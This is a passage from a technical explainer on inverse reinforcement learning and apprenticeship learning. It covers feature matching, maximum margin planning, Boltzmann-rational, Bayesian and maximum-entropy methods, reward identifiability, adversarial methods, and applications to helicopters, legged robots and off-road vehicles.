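Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 × 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. Each region had one feature, which was 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere. They gave each region a positive reward with probability 0.1 and zero reward otherwise. As in Ng and Russell's small grid, 30% of moves went in a random direction. The expert was the optimal policy for the hidden reward.

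They compared their method with three ways of copying the expert. One repeated the expert's action in any cell the expert had visited in the demonstrations, and otherwise acted at random. The other two used a single rule for each region, either taking the expert's most frequent action there or choosing actions at random with the expert's frequencies. The apprenticeship algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying methods needed. The methods with one rule per region never reached the expert's level, because good behaviour differs from cell to cell within a region. When they gave the algorithm the locations of the regions with rewards, but not the sizes of the rewards, it needed even fewer demonstrations.

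So the formula's figure of 100,000 is very cautious, but the test conditions were also favourable. The true reward was exactly linear in the features, and the algorithm planned with a perfect model of the grid. The experimenters also scored the best policy on the algorithm's list, and identifying it requires knowing the true reward.

The highway simulator had no true reward to score policies against. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The 15 features encoded the lane positions and distances that make up the simulator's states. After 30 rounds, the experimenters looked through the policies and chose one.

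| Style | Time in collision, driver | Time in collision, learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right roadside, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

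Abbeel and Ng report that the learned policies reproduced every style "qualitatively", though some features matched less closely. For example, the nasty driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy 32%. They also say that the weights mostly make intuitive sense, and the signs in the table are consistent with that, although their theory gives no guarantees about the weights. Some weights are harder to interpret. For the driver who stayed in the middle lane, the algorithm gave −0.28 to the left lane and −0.51 to the right, though the style involved no preference between the two. Since the learned car never left the middle lane, many other pairs of weights would have produced the same driving.

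The highway experiment showed that the method can learn a driving style from two minutes of driving, with a person choosing the final policy by eye. Tests on real vehicles and helicopters came later.

### As good as the expert, and as bad

An apprentice that matches an expert's feature totals also reproduces the expert's faults. Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that Abbeel and Ng's bound keeps the apprentice from doing much better than the expert as well as much worse. Suppose the expert's totals are (5, 5), both features are desirable, and another policy has totals of (6, 7). That policy is better under every sensible weighting, yet an algorithm that matches totals would avoid it.

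Syed and Schapire therefore also ask the engineer whether each feature is good or bad. They treat the problem as a game in which the apprentice chooses a policy and an imaginary opponent chooses non-negative weights to make that policy look as poor as possible beside the expert. The apprentice can always get at least a draw by copying the expert, and can win if some policy beats the expert on every feature. The number of rounds their algorithm needs also grows only with log k, compared with k log k in Abbeel and Ng's bound.

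In a similar driving simulator, Syed and Schapire demonstrated the behaviour of a bad driver who went slowly, collided 2.23 times a second and left the road 8 times a second. The projection method reproduced all of these figures. Syed and Schapire's method produced a car that drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. Their method produced the same results with no expert at all, so the improvement came from the engineer, who had built into the features that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. An engineer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative, but doing this for every feature makes the method mimic the expert again.

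Recent research also distinguishes matching an expert from recovering the reward. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that an apprentice that can request more demonstrations may stop requesting them for a state once it has identified the better action there, while a learner trying to recover the reward may have reason to continue. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) matches features without computing an explicit reward. It also learns the features, so the engineer doesn't have to list them, but the guarantee then depends on whether the learned features can express the expert's reward.

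### Maximum margin planning

An outdoor robot has to plan routes on maps it has never seen, between new starting points and destinations, and a mixture of policies does not supply this ability. The robot usually has a fast planner, such as the route-finding algorithm A*, which finds the lowest-cost path across a map once every cell has a cost. Engineers set those costs by hand from features such as slope, colour and vegetation. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) instead learned the costs from example paths drawn by a person.

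They treat the task as structured prediction, which means supervised learning where the answer is a whole object with interlocking parts, here a complete path, instead of a single label. For each example map, the learned weights should satisfy

w · f(example path) ≥ w · f(other path) + L(other path)

for every other path. Here f adds up the features along a path, and L, the loss, measures how far the other path departs from the example. A simple loss counts the cells on it that the teacher did not visit. The example thus has to beat a slightly different path by a little and a very different one by a lot.

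Suppose the teacher follows six cells of road around a field that the robot could cross in four cells of grass. If road costs 1 per cell, the road route has the lower total cost whenever grass costs more than 1.5 per cell. The shortcut has a loss of 4, so the margin condition requires 4 × grass cost ≥ 6 + 4, or a grass cost of at least 2.5. The margin adds some safety on other maps, but it doesn't show how much the teacher minds driving on grass.

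There are far too many paths to check one by one. The learning algorithm therefore repeats a short cycle:

1. Discount the cost of each cell according to its loss, so that wrong paths look more attractive than they should.
2. Run the planner on this altered map.
3. Raise the cost of features that the planned path used more than the teacher's path did, and lower the cost of those it used less.

The full objective also penalises large weights, and it permits violations of the condition at a price, since real examples may contradict one another.

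In one experiment, Ratliff and colleagues drew one path on a satellite image that followed the road and another that stayed hidden among the trees. The planner learned a different cost map from each path. On a separate region, it followed roads when using the first map and stayed under cover when using the second. A second experiment used laser measurements from a helicopter flight over the terrain. A classifier trained to predict the teacher's next move was right 70 to 85% of the time but produced poor paths, much as one would expect, since cloning errors accumulate. They also tried learning costs from regions that a trainer had labelled as low or high cost. The resulting maps looked right, but the routes were clearly worse than those learned from example paths.

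Ratliff and colleagues say that their method, maximum margin planning, does not assume the teacher has a reward function. They consider feature matching more demanding because it requires a teacher who acts near-optimally in an MDP and feature totals that the learner can match. Syed and colleagues add that an apprentice with good feature totals may behave quite unlike the expert, whereas the whole aim of maximum margin planning is to behave like the expert.

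That aim is hard to meet when the teacher is inconsistent. If a driver takes the road on Monday and the grass on Tuesday between the same two points, no set of costs makes each route clearly better than the other. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that such conflicts are common when demonstrations are imperfect or when the planner's model omits something the teacher responded to. Feature matching can handle this driver by mixing policies, but many mixtures have the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng offer no principled reason to prefer one.

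## Noisy experts: Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods

Suppose a driver takes the fast route to work 999 times and a scenic route once, after missing a turn. An observer who assumes perfect choices must conclude that the two routes are worth exactly the same, because the fast trips imply that the fast route is worth at least as much as the scenic one, and the scenic trip implies the reverse. That one mistake rules out every reward under which the driver prefers the fast route. In the two-state world, one move from B back to A would likewise leave only the rewards that make A and B equal.

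Maximum margin planning and two of Ng and Russell's algorithms tolerate such conflicts at a penalty, but the engineer sets the penalty, and it doesn't depend on how likely the driver is to make a mistake. From 2007, IRL researchers instead modelled the expert as making each choice with some probability. A choice that is bad under a given reward then counts against that reward without ruling it out.

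### Boltzmann rationality

The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that a person picks options with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / Σ exp(β × value of each available option)

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes choices as random at β = 0 and approaching perfect optimality as β grows. If β = 1 and the driver values the fast route at 2 units more than the scenic one, the probability of taking the fast route is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. For a scenery-lover who values the fast route at 1 unit less than the scenic one, the probability is about 0.27.

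Rust used the same formula in his model of bus engine replacement, and several other arguments lead to it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) assumes that a person settles for an expected reward slightly below the best available. Of all the choice probabilities that give that expected reward, the Boltzmann ones have the highest entropy, meaning they are the most evenly spread. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) cites a 1977 result by Yellott about people who perceive each option's value with independent random error. If adding a third option never changes the relative odds of the first two, these people's choices must follow the Boltzmann formula. In 2015, Matějka and McKay derived the same formula from the cost of acquiring information.

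*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* takes this convergence as evidence that the formula is structurally important. But the arguments rest on assumptions that a person may not satisfy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that people sometimes fail to act optimally in systematic ways, which random noise cannot account for. The formula is still widely used, including for comparisons between two outputs, where it is called the Bradley–Terry model (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023).

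### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Once an observer can calculate the probability of a choice under each candidate reward, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each reward after seeing the choices:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the prior, the probability of the reward before any observation. P(behaviour | R) is the likelihood, and the result is the posterior. Suppose the observer considers only the two drivers above, judges them equally likely, and sees three fast trips followed by a scenic one.

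| Trips so far | Likelihood if fast is worth 2 more | Likelihood if fast is worth 1 less | Posterior that fast is worth 2 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 fast | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.77 |
| 2 fast | 0.776 | 0.072 | 0.91 |
| 3 fast | 0.683 | 0.019 | 0.97 |
| 3 fast, 1 scenic | 0.081 | 0.014 | 0.85 |

The scenic trip lowers the first hypothesis from 0.97 to 0.85, whereas the assumption of perfect choices would have eliminated both.

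Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), extended this calculation to sequences of decisions. They use Q*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The probability of each observed action is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), though they write α for β. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise reward instead of exploring, and that the expert's policy does not change over time. Each observed action is then independent evidence about R, so the observer multiplies the likelihoods as in the table.

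The prior makes explicit the preferences that Ng and Russell had introduced as heuristics. A Laplacian prior, which peaks sharply at zero, encodes the belief that most states have almost no reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under this prior. For adventure games, they instead use a prior that makes neighbouring states likely to have related rewards, because, for example, whether a door is locked no longer matters once the player has picked up the treasure.

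With many states, nobody can list all the possible rewards, so Ramachandran and Amir draw a sample from the posterior using an algorithm called PolicyWalk:

1. Start from a random reward function and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a small change to the reward of one state.
3. If the current policy is no longer optimal under the changed reward, update it, which usually takes only a few steps.
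4. Accept the change if it makes the reward more probable. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old one.
5. Repeat, and average the rewards visited.

An apprentice should act on the posterior mean reward rather than the most probable reward. For any fixed policy, the value V = (I − γP)⁻¹R is linear in R. The policy's expected value over the posterior therefore equals its value under the mean reward, so the best policy for the mean reward also has the highest expected value.

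For example, suppose the probability is 0.4 that the fast route is worth 2 more than the scenic route and 0.6 that it is worth 1 less. The more probable hypothesis favours the scenic route, but the mean advantage of the fast route is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so the apprentice should take the fast route. The theorem applies when the apprentice must choose its policy now. If it could first watch more trips or ask the driver, it might do better by waiting.

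Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated expert had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less value. The experts' errors did not exactly match the Boltzmann formula, which makes the test more informative, but both experts were still programs with a known reward.

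### Maximum entropy over whole routes

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* supplies a reason to prefer one of the many mixtures that match an expert's feature totals. Ziebart and colleagues assign a probability P(ζ) to every path ζ and require the average feature counts to equal the expert's:

Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃

Here f(ζ) lists the feature counts along a path ζ, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and f̃ is their average over the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), among those that satisfy this constraint. This distribution makes some paths more probable than others only as much as the constraint requires.

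The form of this distribution follows from calculus. Maximising the entropy with one multiplier θ for each feature constraint gives log P(ζ) = θ · f(ζ) + constant, and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

The multipliers θ act as reward weights. Dividing by Z(θ), the sum of exp(θ · f(ζ)) over all paths, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting model is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 applied to whole paths, so paths with equal reward are equally likely.

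The best weights are those that make the demonstrations most probable. To find them, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts θ in the direction of the gradient of the log-likelihood:

gradient = expert's average feature counts − model's expected feature counts

Suppose the driver took the fast route on three trips out of four, and the only feature is 1 for the fast route and 0 for the scenic one. At θ = 0, the model gives the fast route a probability of 0.50, so the gradient is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 and the weight should rise. At θ = 2, the probability is 0.88, so the weight should fall. The observed and expected feature counts match at θ = log 3, or about 1.10. If all the observed trips were fast, the gradient would stay positive and the weight would grow without limit. A penalty on large weights prevents this, as a prior does in the Bayesian method.

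The number of paths through a road network grows exponentially with their length, so instead of listing them, the algorithm works backwards from the destination to compute each state's share of Z, which gives the probability of every turn at every junction. It then works forwards from the start to find the expected number of visits to each road. When each action has only one possible outcome, the log-likelihood has no false peaks where the search could get stuck. At the best weights, the model's feature counts equal the expert's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds. Ziebart and colleagues used the method to learn route preferences from taxi drivers' GPS records.

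### Noise at each junction or over the whole route

The Bayesian method applies the Boltzmann formula to each action, while the maximum-entropy method applies it to the whole path. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. Route 3 branches off at the first junction, while routes 1 and 2 share a road and separate later. If the driver chooses at each junction, route 3 has a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. If the driver chooses among whole routes, each has a probability of one third. Choosing at each junction also makes the probabilities change for the return trip, when the driver meets the junctions in the opposite order.

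Now make route 3 worse by half a unit, with β = 1.

| Route | Reward | Noise at each junction | Noise over whole routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

With noise at each junction, the worst route is the most likely one because no other route starts with the same turn. An observer using this model could see the driver take that route most often and still infer that it was the worst.

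Noise over whole routes has its own difficulty, which *LESS is More* (2020) describes as the duplicates problem. Adding a copy of an option gives that option undue weight. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a roundabout the driver takes, most people would count them as one route, but the path model gives them two shares of the probability. The paper proposes a model for robot trajectories that accounts for how similar they are. Either form of noise therefore depends on how the engineer divides the behaviour into options, which the demonstrations do not determine.

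Chance events cause another problem for the path model. Ziebart and colleagues multiply each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of the random events along it. They justify this approximation by assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Suppose a driver can take a safe road with a reward of 2, or a risky one with a reward of 4 or 0, each equally likely. The expected rewards are the same, but the formula gives the risky road probability (0.5e⁴ + 0.5e⁰) / (0.5e⁴ + 0.5e⁰ + e²), or 0.79, because it treats the driver as if they could partly control the random outcome. If the driver actually took each road half the time, the fitted reward would wrongly penalise the risky one.

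Ziebart's 2010 thesis avoids this with maximum causal entropy, in which the driver chooses each action without knowing how later chance events will turn out. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use an equivalent description. The agent maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, where λ = 1/β is the temperature. Its policy is then

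π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ )

where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected V of the next state, and V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ). When actions have certain outcomes, this agrees with the path model. In the example with the risky road, it gives each road a probability of one half.

### Double the rewards, halve the rationality

In all of these formulas, β appears only as a multiplier of the reward. If the fast route is worth 4 units more instead of 2 and β is 0.5 instead of 1, the product is still 2 and the driver still takes the fast route with probability 0.88. The scenery-lover's difference becomes −2, and the probability is still 0.27. The posteriors in the table therefore stay the same, however many trips the observer sees.

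*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) explains that in competitive games, an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a player is highly rational with little at stake or highly irrational with a lot at stake. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* concludes that a claim about the right temperature is meaningless until someone fixes the scale of the reward.

The ambiguity also weakens one of Ramachandran and Amir's results. They prove that, under a uniform prior, PolicyWalk converges in a number of steps that grows roughly as N², where N is the number of states, provided no reward exceeds about 1/N. They regard this limit as harmless because the rewards can be scaled up afterwards without changing the best policy. But shrinking the rewards at a fixed β also makes the assumed expert noisier, so the proof covers only cases where the demonstrations shift the odds between rewards by a limited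 factor.

Researchers usually fix β at a chosen value, which is also standard when they learn rewards from people's comparisons, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). If the person is equally reliable throughout, this choice only sets the units of the reward. But suppose a driver with constant preferences takes the fast route on 95% of mornings and, because of tiredness, on only 70% of evenings. With β fixed at 1, the observer would infer that the fast route is worth 2.94 units more than the alternative in the morning but only 0.85 more in the evening. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) allows for this variation by pairing every candidate reward with the same set of temperatures and assuming that each recorded trajectory comes from one reward and one temperature.

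### What an observer gains from knowing the noise

If β is known, an expert's mistakes are useful evidence about its reward. The two-state agent that never slipped could have had rewards of (0, 1) or (0, 100). Suppose instead that it chooses B 95% of the time from either state, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If reward depends only on the state, the log-odds of choosing B equal γ(R(B) − R(A)), so R(B) − R(A) = log(19)/0.9 = 3.27. With rewards of (0, 1) the agent would have slipped much more often, and with (0, 100) almost never. If R(A) = 0, the earlier detour through C is worth taking when R(B) exceeds about 2.2, so a planner using the inferred reward would take it.

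But if rewards can also depend on the action, the ambiguity returns in a milder form. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any choice of numbers v(s), exactly one reward produces that policy and has v as its value function:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

This is easiest to understand by counting. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The observer is short by n numbers, one for each state. All three rewards below produce the same 95% preference for B:

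| Move | Probability | Reward with v = (0, 0) | Reward with v = (0, 10) | Reward that depends only on the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.95 | −0.05 | −9.05 | 0 |
| A to A | 0.05 | −3.00 | −3.00 | 0 |
| B to B | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 3.27 |
| B to A | 0.05 | −3.00 | 7.00 | 3.27 |

With v = (0, 10), the agent accepts a large immediate penalty to reach B for the sake of later rewards. These differences are exactly those of reward shaping. The constant reward, which fitted every policy of a perfect agent, no longer fits, because an indifferent agent would choose each action half the time. Economists had reached the same conclusion earlier; *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

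To remove the remaining ambiguity, the observer needs to separate immediate rewards from future ones. An agent that ignored the future would reveal how it ranks the immediate rewards in each state, and a patient agent with the same rewards would reveal how it values what comes later. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same reward, under different discount factors or transition probabilities, determine the reward up to a constant if these differ enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the conditions for two or three experts.

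In a numerical test with 10 states and 5 actions, Cao and colleagues fitted a reward to one policy with a discount factor of 0.95. The fitted reward reproduced the policy almost perfectly but was wrong. Adding a second policy with a discount factor of 0.25 recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller. The algorithm used the exact policies, transition probabilities, discount factors and temperature, none of which an observer of people would have. Small errors in estimating the policies can become large errors in the reward when the two situations are too similar.

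Observing a person's behaviour across varied tasks can identify their reward even if that behaviour has no noise. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) assume that a person acts optimally for the sum of a known task reward and an unknown personal reward that stays the same across tasks. In their example, a self-driving car earns its task reward for parallel parking but has no information about the person's objection to boxing in neighbouring cars.

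If the learner may design the tasks, it can find the personal rewards by binary search. From each state, the person can either stay put or move to a reference state whose reward is zero. Suppose the personal reward for a state is 0.3. The person stays when the task reward there is 0, leaves when it is −0.5, and stays when it is −0.25, so the personal reward lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The learner can search all states at once, and if every personal reward lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to estimate each to within 0.01. The known task rewards also fix the scale of the personal rewards, as the price of an engine did for Rust.

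If the learner can't choose the tasks, it may never identify the reward, so Amin and colleagues instead limit how often it surprises the person. Their algorithm keeps a region of possible rewards, acts on the one at its centre, and uses each correction to discard about half of the region. The number of mistakes whose loss exceeds what the person will tolerate is at most of order d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of reward weights and ε is the tolerated loss. The person has to notice each mistake, and the correction comes only afterwards. Amin and colleagues present the work as relevant to AI safety, but the bound gives little protection where a single mistake would be irreversible.

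More recent papers have extended these results without removing the ambiguity. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives error bounds for finite data, but only for one reward chosen from those that fit. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers continuous states and actions, where the reward is identifiable only up to shaping and changes in situations the expert never encounters. For games, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds only a reward that leads to approximately the same strategic behaviour.

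### Neural networks and usable rewards

Neural networks let researchers replace the hand-picked features with a learned function, but computing Z then requires summing over paths that nobody can enumerate. Finn, Levine and Abbeel's *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) estimates Z by sampling paths. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the reward to make the demonstrations more probable relative to the sampled paths, and training the policy to produce paths that score highly under the current reward. The learned reward function may include shaping that suits only the training environment.

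In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016) point out that many users of IRL only want the policy. Their method trains a classifier, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's state–action pairs from the learner's, and trains the policy to produce pairs that the discriminator can't distinguish from the expert's. The policy learns to visit each pair about as often as the expert does, which amounts to matching feature totals with a separate feature for every pair. GAIL does not return a usable reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when the discriminator can no longer distinguish the expert from the learner at all, it outputs 0.5 for every state and action, which gives a planner nothing to optimise.

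Fu and colleagues' own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), builds a reward into the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the reward, and h accounts for the shaping. If f could be any function of state and action, training would drive it to log π(a | s), which is the reward with v = (0, 0) in the last table. That reward scores each action by how often the expert takes it, so in a changed environment it may still encourage the old behaviour. Making g depend only on the state prevents this. Fu and colleagues show that when actions have deterministic outcomes and the true reward also depends only on the state, g equals the true reward up to a constant.

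Their proof also needs a condition on how the environment connects its states. Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues had not stated precisely what choice of actions the condition requires, and that on some readings it is too weak. Some such condition is necessary because if, for example, a shuttle alternates between a depot and a city whatever the driver does, adding c to the depot's reward and subtracting c/γ from the city's changes no decision.

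In experiments with simulated experts, AIRL imitated about as well as GAIL when the environment stayed the same and much better when the dynamics changed. AIRL's reward is the most usable of the three, provided the person cares only about states. If a driver enjoys overtaking itself, for example, a reward based only on states may assign that value to being in front.

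## What inverse reinforcement learning achieved in robots and cars

The experts in the AIRL experiments were programs, as they had been in most earlier tests of IRL. From 2006, researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon also used human demonstrations to control real helicopters, walking robots and off-road vehicles. These became some of the best-known successes of learning from demonstration, but the researchers used only some of the demonstrations to infer the weights in a reward function. They used others to infer a path to follow or a model of how the machine responds to its controls.

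### Helicopter aerobatics

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) flew a radio-controlled helicopter about 1.4 metres long through four manoeuvres that no computer had completed before. Two were a forward flip and a sideways roll at low speed. The other two were funnels, in which the steeply pitched helicopter flies sideways in a circle with its tail or nose pointing at the centre.

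The researchers needed a dynamics model before they could plan. A human pilot flew for about five minutes, varying each control in turn, and they fitted equations to the data to predict the helicopter's accelerations from its state and control inputs. For the funnels, they added data from the pilot's own funnels.

The reward function had 24 features, including the squared errors in position, speed and orientation relative to a target, the squared control inputs, and the squared change in those inputs from one moment to the next. Each feature carried a penalty, and the weights determined, for example, how far the helicopter could drift before the controller moved the controls sharply. To find the weights, Abbeel and colleagues recorded a pilot's flight and ran Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm. The intermediate weights it produced during its search were "often unsafe to fly". A bad intermediate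 policy can crash a helicopter, though it does no damage in a highway simulator.

They therefore chose the weights by hand, comparing the helicopter's flight with the pilot's and adjusting the weights on the features that differed most. For the flip, they spent about an hour finding weights that worked in simulation. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it never did when the pilot flipped it, so they increased the penalty on changes in the controls. They say they followed the philosophy of the IRL algorithm but not its strict formulation.

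The controller flew a tail-in funnel with a 5-metre radius for twelve circuits, with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. Expert pilots can sustain that for one or two circuits at most. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010), a later paper from the same group, describes the flips and rolls as reliable but only at the level of a novice.

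The later work, which produced whole airshows, inferred the pilot's intended path instead of reward weights. It used a method that Coates, Abbeel and Ng had introduced in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*. The pilot flies a manoeuvre about ten times, and the engineers keep the best five or so. None is perfect, but the errors differ between attempts, so together the attempts contain information about the intended path.

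The method treats each attempt as a noisy copy of a hidden path, stretched in some places and compressed in others. It alternates between aligning the attempts in time and estimating the path that best fits both the attempts and the helicopter's dynamics. Averaging the attempts without aligning them would not recover the path. If one loop takes four seconds and another takes five, the average at the fourth second mixes a finished loop with an unfinished one, and the result may be a path that no helicopter could fly. The engineers can also add advice an instructor would give, such as that a flip should stay in one place. They use the aligned attempts to correct the dynamics model too, whose errors in vertical acceleration had reached 3g in some manoeuvres.

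The engineers then chose a reward function that penalises departures from the inferred path. Abbeel and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of such rewards worked well, probably because the path was already close to one the helicopter could fly. They list IRL under related work and describe it as research that extracts a reward function "rather than a trajectory".

The results were much better than in 2006. On its first attempt at one airshow routine, the helicopter had a typical position error of 3.29 metres, and adding data from its own flights to the dynamics model reduced this to 1.75 metres. In repeated rolls it drifted about half as far as it had under the earlier controller. The engineers had tried and failed to write down a path for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum with its tail towards the ground. With the inferred path, the helicopter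 flew the manoeuvre on the first attempt. The pilot agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations. The helicopter also landed 25 times with its engine off, without damage. For those landings the engineers set the target speeds to typical values from the pilot's glides and slowed down his best demonstration of the final flare, so that the helicopter would stop moving forward before it touched down.

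This can still be called reward learning, as Abbeel and colleagues do in the heading of their method section, because a penalty for leaving a path is a reward function. The path is the important part of that function. But such a reward covers only one manoeuvre and does not represent why the pilot flies it that way. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, calls the helicopter flights stunning but classes them with work on fixed trajectories, which has limited ability to generalise to new circumstances. He adds that the boundary is not sharp, since a library of trajectories can be made to generalise broadly. Abbeel and colleagues likewise suggest that a planner could combine learned manoeuvres into missions that nobody had demonstrated.

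### Reward weights for walking and parking

Work on LittleDog, a small four-legged robot built by Boston Dynamics, is a clearer case of reward inference. The robot has twelve motors and has to cross rough ground without falling. In *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, Kolter, Abbeel and Ng split the task into levels. One planner chooses a path for the body, another chooses footsteps along that path, and a third works out the joint movements.

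The reward for a footstep depends on the slope and roughness of the ground, the distance of the foot from its preferred position, the shape of the triangle formed by the other three feet, and similar features. There are 25 features in total, according to lecture slides on Abbeel and Ng's method. It is hard to specify how the robot should trade these features off, and even an expert would struggle to demonstrate a complete set of good footsteps across difficult ground. Kolter and colleagues therefore asked for advice on each level separately.

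For the footsteps, a person looked for places where the robot had stepped badly and marked where the foot should have gone. Each mark means that the chosen foothold has a higher reward than every other foothold within reach. Suppose, in a simplified version, that the cost of a foothold is a weighted sum of its slope and its distance from the preferred position. The robot chose a foothold with slope 3 and distance 1, and the person marked one with slope 1 and distance 2. Then

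w_slope × 1 + w_distance × 2 ≤ w_slope × 3 + w_distance × 1

so a unit of distance can cost at most twice as much as a unit of slope. The mark concerns only the quality of the step itself, so the learner does not have to separate immediate rewards from later ones, as it must when it observes a whole policy.

The person drew one complete path for the body. Kolter and colleagues assumed that the reward for a body position is the average reward of the footholds it makes available. The path and the footsteps then constrain the same weights, so the learner can fit both at once, with penalties for conflicting advice.

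The training data consisted of one path and 20 footstep marks on fairly easy terrain and took about 10 minutes to collect. The robot then crossed that terrain and a much harder one.

| Advice given | Training terrain | Test terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Path and footsteps | 31.03 s | 35.25 s |
| Footsteps only | 33.46 s | 45.70 s |
| Path only | Fell | Fell |
| None | 40.25 s | Fell |

Kolter and colleagues had earlier spent several weeks tuning a controller by hand. None of the hand-tuned versions did significantly better than the learned controller, and many did substantially worse. In public evaluations of LittleDog controllers, the fastest time by any team was 39 seconds, although Kolter and colleagues caution that a direct comparison is difficult. The result comes from a single test terrain, but it supports two of the field's main claims, that a person can show trade-offs more quickly than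 engineers can write them down and that the learned weights carry over to harder ground. The designers still supplied the features, the division into levels and a rule against hitting obstacles. In a simulated grid with 100 rooms, the hierarchical method did better with few demonstrations, but an ordinary method without levels overtook it once there were enough.

The same approach worked for a car. In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) used a few demonstrations to infer the trade-offs in a robotic car's cost function. According to course slides from McGill University, the function penalized leaving the road, driving in reverse, switching between forward and reverse, straying from the lane and turning sharply. The algorithm fitted the weights to a person's driving in one parking lot, and a planner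 used them in another lot, given its map and a starting point. The slides on Abbeel and Ng's method show three driving styles learned this way: careful, sloppy and tolerant of reversing. The algorithm inferred how a person likes to get to a parking space, but the engineers specified which space.

### Off-road vehicles and route choice

Crusher was an off-road vehicle built for a research project of DARPA, a US military agency. It had to find its own way between waypoints 0.5 to 10 kilometres apart. Its cameras and laser sensors measured features of the ground such as colour, texture and shape. A cost function turned those features into a single cost for each place on the map, and a planner looked for the route with the lowest total cost. Bagnell reports that the cost function needed more changes and engineering effort than any other piece of code. Engineers had to check the costs again whenever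 they replaced a sensor or altered the planner.

Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) instead learned the costs from an expert's driving, for what the vehicle sensed on the way and for data available beforehand. Bagnell explains the principle with an algorithm called LEARCH (Learning to Search). Like maximum margin planning, it repeatedly plans a route, compares it with the expert's and corrects the costs where the two differ. To make each correction, it trains a predictor to estimate from a place's features whether its cost should go up or down, then adds the predictor to the cost function. The predictor can be a neural network, so the cost doesn't have to be a weighted sum of the features.

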